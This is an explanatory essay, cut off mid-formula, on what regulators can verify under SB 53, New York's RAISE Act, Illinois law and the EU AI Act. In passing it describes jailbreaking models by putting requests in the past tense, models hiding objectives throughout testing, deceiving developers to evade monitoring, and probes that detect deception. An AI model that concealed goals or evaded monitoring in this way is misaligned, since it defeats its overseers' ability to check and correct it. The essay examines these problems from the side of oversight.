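# Verification gaps in AI safety law: what regulators can and cannot check

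## What a rule needs before it can bind

AI safety law places legal duties on companies building the most capable AI models. These duties are meant to prevent serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a model acting outside its developer's control. The European Union, California and South Korea have all passed such laws. Most of the conduct they govern takes place inside a small number of companies, on private computers, so regulators need some way to find out whether a company has kept its duties. The verification gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what an outsider can establish with the access and methods available. Its size depends partly on the technology and partly on how legislators wrote the rule.

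### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing prose, programming, analysing images and operating a computer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a company as a frontier developer if it trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends an existing one, by training it further or giving it tools to use.

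*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer builds an AI model. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge body of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong, such as the next word of a sentence. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Finally, the developer adds other software (filters, a chat window, web access) and deploys the model, either to customers or only to its own staff. Internal deployment matters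 for law because nobody outside the company need ever see the model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an outside scientist cannot simply repeat the work to check it.

Running a trained model is called inference, and it does not change the model's weights. A developer can still make a model more capable without retraining it, by giving it better tools or more computing time. Many current models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and they do better with more time for those steps.

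Developers don't program a frontier model's abilities into it directly, and no one can work them out by inspecting the finished model, the way an engineer can calculate a bridge's load from its drawings. The developer has every weight in a file, but there are billions or trillions of them, and the network spreads any one piece of knowledge across a great many. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, have to make major simplifying assumptions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that interpretability techniques can mislead when used incorrectly. Developers therefore learn what a model can do mostly by testing it, in what are called capability evaluations.

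Tests cover only a sample of a model's possible behavior, so they miss some failures. Bengio and colleagues give two examples. Researchers got past the safety training of some models by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Others found that models fine-tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although they scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Manufacturers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable figure for the chance that a model will behave in a particular harmful way.

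### The chain of enforcement

An enforceable rule needs a stated condition, evidence about whether the condition holds, someone with access to that evidence, a standard for judging it, and a consequence for a company that fails the standard. A speed limit has all five. The condition is that cars travel no faster than 50 kilometres an hour. A moving car reflects a radar signal, which provides evidence that a police officer can collect from beside a public road. The officer compares the reading from a calibrated instrument with the limit on the sign, and a driver who exceeded the limit is fined.

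Enforcing a speed limit looks trivial because every step is easy. If the rule were "drive considerately", the radar would still work, but driver and officer could argue about what the reading proves. If the law instead forbade drivers to intend to speed tomorrow, the condition would be clear and the fine could be enormous, but the officer would have no way to measure the intention. Some of the duties now proposed or enacted for AI resemble the ban on intentions more than the speed limit.

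A weak link can be hard to see from the text of a law, because the company often supplies the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, distinguish legal sufficiency from verification feasibility. A developer may satisfy the letter of a statute by filing documents and attesting to its own conduct, even though an independent checker has no way to test the claim in those documents. The claim may well be true, but it is trusted more than the evidence justifies.

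### What a company knows and what a court can see

Economists who study contracts distinguish facts that the parties can observe from facts that a court can verify. Engert (2015) describes the theory's usual assumption that both parties can see how some important matter turned out but the court cannot, so the court cannot enforce a contract that depends on it. People who draft contracts seem to know this. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) cites research on venture capital deals, in which control of a start-up often passes to the investor when earnings or net worth fall below a set figure. The investor presumably cares about much more than earnings, including how well the founder does the job, but earnings are something a court can verify.

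The same distinction between what insiders know and what a regulator can verify applies in AI safety law. A team might test a model for dangerous skills with poor tools and little computing time, because a high score would delay the release. Everyone on the team would know the test was weak, but the report to the regulator would contain only a score. The regulator could verify the weakness only with evidence such as logs the company had to keep, a rerun of the test by an auditor with the right to do one, or testimony from an employee. What regulators can verify therefore depends partly on the law, since legislators can require the logs and protect the employee.

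Economists have made a similar point against the theory itself. Engert reports their objection that a well-designed contract can force the parties to disclose what they have observed, so "unverifiable" facts can become verifiable. The objection has force only for facts that somebody has observed, and often nobody has observed the relevant facts about a frontier model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief on the prospects for checking developers' claims, notes that many properties of these models are hard to verify directly even for the developers. A disclosure duty can make a company reveal that a test was weak, but the company can't disclose what it doesn't know about the model.

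### Outcome, process and input rules

How much a regulator has to verify depends on what the rule is about. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by whether it intervenes at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity.

An outcome rule sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Coglianese and Lazer call this performance-based regulation, and one of their examples is a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical. The employer may meet the limit by installing fans, changing the recipe or handing out masks. The corresponding rule for AI would be that a model must not enable mass harm.

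A process rule governs how the firm does its work. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation, and food safety is the familiar case. Under the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules, a meat plant must list what could go wrong at each stage, pick the points where it can control those hazards, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits, plan its response when one is exceeded, and keep records of all this. The department does not choose the limits. An AI law works in much the same way if it requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and document what they find.

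Input rules attach duties to the resources a firm uses. Coglianese and Lazer have no such class (their remaining category, technology-based regulation, prescribes particular equipment or methods), but they describe the idea in a footnote. A regulator can work out how much carbon dioxide a plant emits by measuring its fuel, without a detector on the chimney, because chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a tonne of a given fuel produces. The AI counterpart is a duty that begins when a developer uses more than a certain amount of computing power, but computing power has no such fixed relationship to harm.

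Coglianese and Lazer also argue that outcome rules work where government can measure the outcome, or something closely correlated with it, at low cost, and that prescribing technology works where firms resemble one another and their methods are stable. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for process rules, since the firm knows far more about its own hazards than the government does. Frontier AI fits that description closely, because nobody wants to wait for the worst harms to happen in order to measure them, and the methods change from month to month.

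But to enforce a process rule, a regulator must be able to tell a serious plan from one written for show. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, which found that meat inspectors typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate the plants' plans. They add that when a rule calls for an "appropriate" procedure, both the firm and the inspector may be unsure what that means. A regulator can easily verify that a plan exists, but judging whether it is any good can be nearly as hard as verifying the outcome it is supposed to secure.

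### When compliance pays

The economics of inspection gives a simple condition for the last link of the chain. Let g be what a firm gains by breaking a rule, F the penalty, and p the probability that the breach leads to the penalty. A firm that cares only about money, and treats a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 as a loss of $10, complies if

p × F ≥ g.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains $20 million by skipping a set of safety tests and releasing its model early, and that the penalty is $100 million. Compliance pays if p, the probability of being penalized, is at least 0.2. The regulator inspects half of all developers each year, and inspectors who open the files always notice missing tests. Then p is 0.5, the expected penalty is $50 million, and the developer runs the tests.

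If the rule instead requires the tests to be adequate, as the legislator wanted in the first place, inspectors still visit half the developers but recognise an inadequate test only one time in ten. The probability p is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance of recognition, or 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The expected penalty falls to $5 million, and cheating leaves the developer $15 million better off. Even if inspectors visited every developer every year, p would rise only to 0.1 and the expected penalty to $10 million, still half of the gain. The penalty would then have to double to $200 million to match the gain.

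This can happen even when inspectors are present. American law has long required continuous inspection of meat plants, where officials look at and smell carcasses, a method called "poke and sniff". In the terms of the example, the chance of inspection was 1. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the method does poorly at finding microbial contamination, which inspectors can barely see or smell. Laboratory tests can find it, but they cover a limited number of samples, and some meat has to ship before the results arrive.

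Mistakes in the other direction weaken deterrence as well. Say that inspectors visit with probability q, condemn a firm in breach with probability r, and wrongly condemn a compliant firm with probability f. Complying no longer brings safety from the penalty, only a lower risk of it, and the condition becomes

q × (r − f) × F ≥ g.

If inspectors condemn good and bad tests equally often, r − f is zero, and the firm faces the same risk of a penalty whether or not it complies. No penalty, however large, then gives it a reason to comply. Politicians usually respond to weak enforcement by raising fines, but higher fines work only where inspectors can tell a breach from compliance.

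The inequality leaves out a lot, including firms' concern for their reputation and many managers' preference for obeying the law. Sometimes g is negative, because the conduct that the rule requires pays for itself. A Massachusetts law requires large users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, but not to carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the planned projects. That is encouraging, though the firms were reporting on themselves and "at least some" is a low bar. Compliance looks less likely to pay for itself in frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, so the gain from skimping on tests may be large just when they matter most.

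### No access, no method, no agreed standard

A verification gap can have three quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the evidence exists and there is a way to read it, but the person who ought to check it has no access. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it answers. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses (an r of at least 0.95) and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones (an f of 0.01). The researchers tested them on constructed scenarios, so they may perform worse in real use. Using a probe requires the model's weights and internal activity, which independent checkers working under current laws do not have. Bengio and colleagues note that developers also keep much of what they know about their training data and internal test results to themselves.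 A legislature can fix this kind of gap by giving checkers a right of access, at some risk to trade secrets and security.

In other cases nobody has a method of checking, so a right of entry would change little. Behavioural tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear success is enough, but they cannot show that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues but does not reveal under test. As Seth and Sankarapu argue, a model that conceals such a goal throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so r equals f for an inspector who sees only that record. They also think that interpretability, which looks inside the model, is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, compared policy documents from the EU, the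 US and China with the technical state of the art and found several requirements that depended on tools that were undeveloped or did not exist. Only research can close this sort of gap, and legislation cannot determine when that will happen.

The remaining cause is the lack of an agreed standard. Hart's lecture gives the example of a power plant that signs a long contract with the coal mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and the parties cannot specify in advance what "pure" means. Ten years later, the impurity that matters is ash. Both sides can see that the coal is full of it, but the mine may still be within its rights because the contract sets no limit on ash. AI law also has undefined terms. The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that it defines no threshold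 for correctness and names no way of checking it. Somebody has to decide how much is too much, and more measurement does not settle that. Bengio and colleagues expect acceptable levels of risk to vary between regions, so different governments may decide differently.

The causes often occur together, and fixing one tends to expose the next. A regulator who obtained a model's weights would still need a test to run on them and a pass mark for that test. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues stress that even if scientists filled the gaps in their understanding of these models, developers would still hold critical information that outsiders lack.

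## What current AI safety laws require and what can be checked

Four laws impose most of the safety duties on American and European developers of frontier models: one each in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act. They consist mainly of process rules. The three American laws share long passages, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes them as a de facto national standard, since developers are unlikely to build separate models for separate states.

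### When each law applies

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sources disagree about the date because the original 2025 text would have taken effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces that with the January 2027 date, which the law firm Davis Polk also gives. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

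The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its main duties, to publish a safety framework and submit to an annual audit, begin a year later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

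All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve their heaviest duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. They define catastrophic risk, in the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. None of the laws sets a probability threshold for "material".

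The duties differ a good deal in the evidence they give an outsider to examine.

| Duty | Evidence it produces | Who can examine it | Could the evidence show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (California, New York, Illinois from 2028) | A document on the company's website | Anyone, except for redacted passages | Yes, if the document is missing or omits a topic; hardly, if it is only weak |
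| Follow the framework (same states) | Published summaries of tests; internal records | The public sees the summaries; the Attorney General can seek the records; an auditor sees them in Illinois from 2028 | Where the framework makes a precise promise |
| Make no misleading statement about catastrophic risk (same states) | The statement, and records of what the company knew | The public sees the statement; the Attorney General can seek the records | Yes, if the records contradict the statement |
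| Report critical safety incidents (same states) | A report to the state | State officials | Yes, if an unreported incident comes to light some other way |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use (same states) | A confidential summary, normally every three months | State officials | Yes, if the summary is missing; hardly, if it is incomplete |
| Test models by state-of-the-art methods (EU) | Test records | The Commission, which can also test the model | Yes, if tests are missing or plainly outdated |
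| Assess and mitigate systemic risk (EU) | Risk assessments and records of safeguards | The Commission and experts it appoints | For omissions, yes; for a level of risk that is too high, only by judgement |
| Keep catastrophic risk low (no state law requires it) | Test results and arguments about them | Whoever has access to the model | Seldom before harm occurs |

### Publishing a framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Anyone can check online that the document exists and covers all ten topics.

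The company decides what to write under each heading. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches outside assessment, and one that wrote "we seldom use outside assessors" would arguably meet that requirement. RAISE is slightly more demanding because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. New York's Attorney General could cite those words to challenge a very thin document, but a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

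SB 53 allows a developer to redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must explain the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years, so that it is available as evidence in a later lawsuit. The developer may also change its framework, but must publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not forbid the new version from being weaker than the old one.

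### Following it

SB 53 then requires the developer to comply with what it has written, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

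The company writes the standard against which the state will judge it. If a developer promises to run a named test before every release, the Attorney General can check whether it did, but a promise of "appropriate" testing gives him very little to check. A careful company lawyer would therefore prefer the vaguer promise, and the law offers no reward for a precise one.

The public evidence of compliance is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new model. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. Illinois will require these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That should make companies easier to compare, though it doesn't ensure that the summaries are good. From 2028 Illinois will also require an independent auditor to report each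 year on whether the developer has "substantially complied".

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, the document in which OpenAI classifies its models' risks and sets safeguards for each level. OpenAI was, in effect, treating the model as good enough at coding to help cause significant harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

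OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

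OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It concluded that the safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because it believed the model lacked long-range autonomy.

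To establish a breach, the Attorney General would have to win two separate arguments. The first is over what the requirement means. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The second argument is over whether the safety report changed the requirement. If it did, OpenAI had modified its framework, and SB 53's rules on publishing and justifying a material modification might apply. Those rules would not apply if the report only explained what the requirement had always meant.

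The other argument is about the model, and it would arise even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading. OpenAI said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it in "proxy evaluations", which test something related to the ability, and that internal experts had confirmed this judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked long-range autonomy. The benchmark results are suggestive, but they don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold that nobody has defined. The state would need to show that the model had an ability for which its developer had no definitive test.

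Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53, so neither the Midas Project nor Encode could ask a court to impose one on OpenAI. When Nolan asked the Attorney General's office, it said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 doesn't require the office to tell complainants what happened to their complaints. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from the office's silence that OpenAI complied, or even that the office investigated.

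The law still accomplished something here. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report, and publication is now compulsory. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires only that a company follow a plan it chooses and can change, and be honest about it. That freedom also makes violations hard to prove, because the company decides how clearly to write its plan.

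### Making no misleading statement

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about their compliance with the framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. New York and Illinois copied both the ban and the exception.

This duty is easiest to enforce when a company's public statements contradict its own records. If a developer announces that it ran ten tests and its files show six, the Attorney General has a straightforward case, if he can obtain the files. The law gives him no special right to inspect a developer's computers, but he can use his general powers of investigation and demand documents in a lawsuit. SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report their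 company to him with reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the law.

The ban does much less when a company is unaware of a risk. A developer that sincerely reports a low risk based on reasonable but inadequate tests has not made an unlawful statement, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. This exception is sensible, because without it a prudent company would publish as little as the law allowed. But it means the ban enforces only honesty about the evidence and doesn't help a regulator learn whether that evidence was strong enough.

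The penalties also have a gap. Any frontier developer, large or small, must refrain from misleading statements, publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. But the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue does not face them if it breaches these duties.

### Reporting to the state

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has occurred. All three states require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

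These deadlines are fairly hard to enforce because they depend on when someone inside the company knew something. New York and Illinois reduce this problem by counting from when the developer had the relevant facts, which regulators can establish from emails and logs. California's word "discovering" leaves a company more room to say it was still investigating.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft alone would not trigger a report if nobody had yet been hurt. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

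Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are the state's only regular source of information about models that the public never sees. California requires a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, while New York's new AI office must agree to any different schedule. Officials receive the summary without the underlying results and have no right under these provisions to rerun the tests. New York may later require more, since its office can make rules that add reporting requirements.

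RAISE also has a duty that is simple to enforce, though it concerns the least important information in the law. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contact persons, and renew it every two years. The office can see at once whether the statement has arrived, and can levy $1,000 for each day it is missing.

### What the European Commission can demand

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes four main duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

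The Commission has far stronger investigative powers than any of the three American states. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer for refusing access or supplying misleading information, without first proving that the model is dangerous.

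The EU's maximum fine for a developer that acted intentionally or negligently is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Compliance pays when p × F ≥ g. Suppose again that skipping a set of tests gains a developer $20 million. Under California's SB 53, where F is $1 million, the developer would still be $19 million ahead even if detection were certain (p = 1), unless a court counted many separate violations. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum is €600 million. At that level, a €20 million gain would stop being worthwhile once p reached 20/600, or one in thirty, though few courts or regulators start with the maximum.

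Even with access and large fines, regulators lack a clear standard, because "state of the art", "adequate" and "mitigate" do not specify how much is enough. Until official technical standards exist, a developer may demonstrate compliance through the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which each developer writes a safety framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission has more power than California to seek evidence beyond such a document, but it could still face a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, about what a company's own criteria meant and whether its model had met them.

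### The duty that SB 53 left out

None of the three state laws forbids a developer from creating a catastrophic risk. In SB 53's findings, the legislature states that its aim is "to create more transparency" and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. A company could publish a framework, follow it fully, report honestly that its model posed a serious danger, and still release the model without breaking SB 53.

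In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, contrasts the bill's "kill switch", testing regime and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with SB 53's lighter demands.

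SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would have been very hard to enforce before any harm occurred, because a court would have needed some estimate of the risk and some idea of how much was reasonable. The bill's other duties varied in how easily they could be checked. An official can ask a company to demonstrate that it can shut down the copies of a model on its own machines, though the demonstration wouldn't cover a stolen copy. An official can also check for an audit by asking for the auditor's contract and report. When California replaced SB 1047, it dropped the duty that was hardest to verify, but also some that were comparatively easy, including the annual audit and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois has since adopted both, and New York has adopted the deadline.

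Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them. They overstate the change by including civil penalties among the things dropped, since section 22757.15 still provides for them, though they are much smaller.

### An inventory of 21 instruments

The same paper tries to measure how widespread the problem is. It lists 21 governance instruments, including statutes, voluntary codes, a treaty, the vetoed SB 1047 and the developers' own safety frameworks. For each, it assesses how much access to a model the accepted evidence implicitly assumes and how much access independent evaluators actually have.

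The access needed to check each instrument is rated on a five-level scale: using the model through its ordinary interface, reading documentation, seeing some of the model's internal activity, having the full weights and training data, and state inspection with statutory powers. Evaluators' current access is taken to be the highest level that organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute routinely obtained under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument is Green if that access is sufficient, Amber if arrangements for controlled access could close the gap, and Red if closing it would take access or tools that evaluators do not yet use at scale.

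Three rows in their table are Red: SB 53, SB 1047, and the EU AI Act's articles on human oversight and conformity assessment for high-risk systems. They give the number as four in the text, apparently because they count SB 1047 twice. Sixteen rows are Amber, including the EU AI Act's Article 55, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. Only Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is partly Green. It mostly tests specific properties, such as bias and robustness, against defined inputs, and an outsider can measure these without seeing inside the model.

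Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the colours depend heavily on judgement. They checked four rows against the primary legal texts and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the others. The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy is Amber, although the table assigns it no level of access. SB 53 and Article 55 have the same access code, ordinary use plus documentation, but one is Red and the other Amber.

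Their worked example for SB 53 shows how this happened. They reason that a transparency report can be meaningful only if the developer can establish that its model has no hidden objectives and limited potential to escape control. Documents and ordinary testing cannot establish either, so they chose Red. But SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses and manages risk, summarize the results, and be honest about both. It does not require the developer to certify either property. On this narrower reading, an outsider with the right records could verify much of what the law requires, and the Red cell mainly reflects what readers might wrongly take compliance to prove.

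Seth and Sankarapu nearly concede this in an appendix, where they acknowledge that many instruments deliberately require an accountable process but not proof of the outcome, so the gap is partly by design. They also recoded the five most contestable Amber rows and found that 17 of the 21 instruments still had a gap for at least one kind of claim. The inventory is good evidence that laws and codes in many places encourage conclusions that the evidence accepted under them cannot support, but it is weaker evidence for ranking one law against another.

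### Laws that exist to produce evidence

Supporters of SB 53 accept, in their main defence of it, that the state cannot yet verify safety. Bommasani, Singer, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, proposed an approach they called "trust but verify", and SB 53 draws on their work. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to carrying out this approach. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the California report.

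Singer and colleagues describe what they call an evidence dilemma. If governments regulate AI too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can draw on. Because companies have most of the expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. On this view, weak frameworks and differences in how companies describe their tests are not serious objections. Legislators can see these weaknesses only because the documents are public, and can then write a stricter law.

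California's SB 53 is defensible as a first law, and some of the evidence it produces is new. The state's legislature observed that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so requiring publication adds less than it might appear to. But the summaries of internal risk, incident reports and protected disclosures by staff give officials information that companies had little reason to volunteer. The law also directs the state's Department of Technology to favour definitions that outsiders can verify when it reviews the law's definitions each year.

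The "verify" half is much less developed. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its use of outside assessors but doesn't require it to use any. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will get only anonymised incident totals, in an annual report that begins in 2027. Independent researchers, who might be best placed to learn from this evidence, will therefore see the least of it. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They know the subject well but are also close to it, as one of them has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports and another has joined Anthropic.

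*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes SB 53 by quoting the California report that inspired it, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report cited the tobacco industry, which had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and concluded that independent verification was necessary to validate companies' claims. If Congress copied SB 53 as it stands, federal law would require disclosure but little independent verification.

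The proposed federal FRONTIER Act is still a draft and imposes no duties. If a federal law passes, California's SB 53 will not apply where federal law preempts it. California may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

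## Measuring what a model can do

Much of the evidence AI safety laws call for comes from capability evaluations. A tester chooses a threat, builds tasks to represent it, tries to draw out the model's full ability, scores the answers, compares the score with a threshold, and infers how dangerous the model is. Each step involves choices that can change the result.

### A virology test from start to finish

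OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, gives enough detail to follow one evaluation from start to finish. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological risk if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge (what people learn at the bench and seldom write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore tests the model with four sets of questions about laboratory work.

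One set consists of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely succeeds, since four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024.

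The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out a model's ability. OpenAI tried several prompts and kinds of scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It also had to account for refusals, because it trains its models to decline some questions whose answers could help with either medicine or weapons, and a refusal hides whether the model knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78 per cent when refusals were counted as wrong and 63.11 per cent when they were counted as right.

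OpenAI based its threshold on the scores of human experts. SecureBio had given the test to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1 per cent, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 per cent. OpenAI rounded this to 31 per cent as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Astra easily exceeded that threshold under either way of counting refusals, but refusals mattered more elsewhere.

| Question set | Expert threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right |
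|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The tacit-knowledge set has only 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and fully or partly declined to answer another 16. Astra falls well short of the threshold if those 16 count as wrong and clears it if they count as right. SecureBio, which leaves refused questions out of its scores, tested a pre-release version of Astra on the virology questions and reported 57.8 per cent.

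OpenAI counted three of the four sets as above the threshold and decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution. That decision was a judgement, because the scores show that Astra answers certain laboratory questions better than most experts, but not that a novice could do the laboratory work with its help. OpenAI says that studies of people working in real laboratories may change its conclusion.

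### Why a score is a lower bound

Completing a task without help shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. The prompt may have been poor, or the model may have refused, run out of time or had a broken tool. OpenAI stopped relying on one of its older tests of research skill partly because some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 post about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists software bugs among the limitations of pass rates.

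Let S(e) be a model's score on some set of tasks with elicitation e, and let C be the highest score that any elicitation could produce. Then

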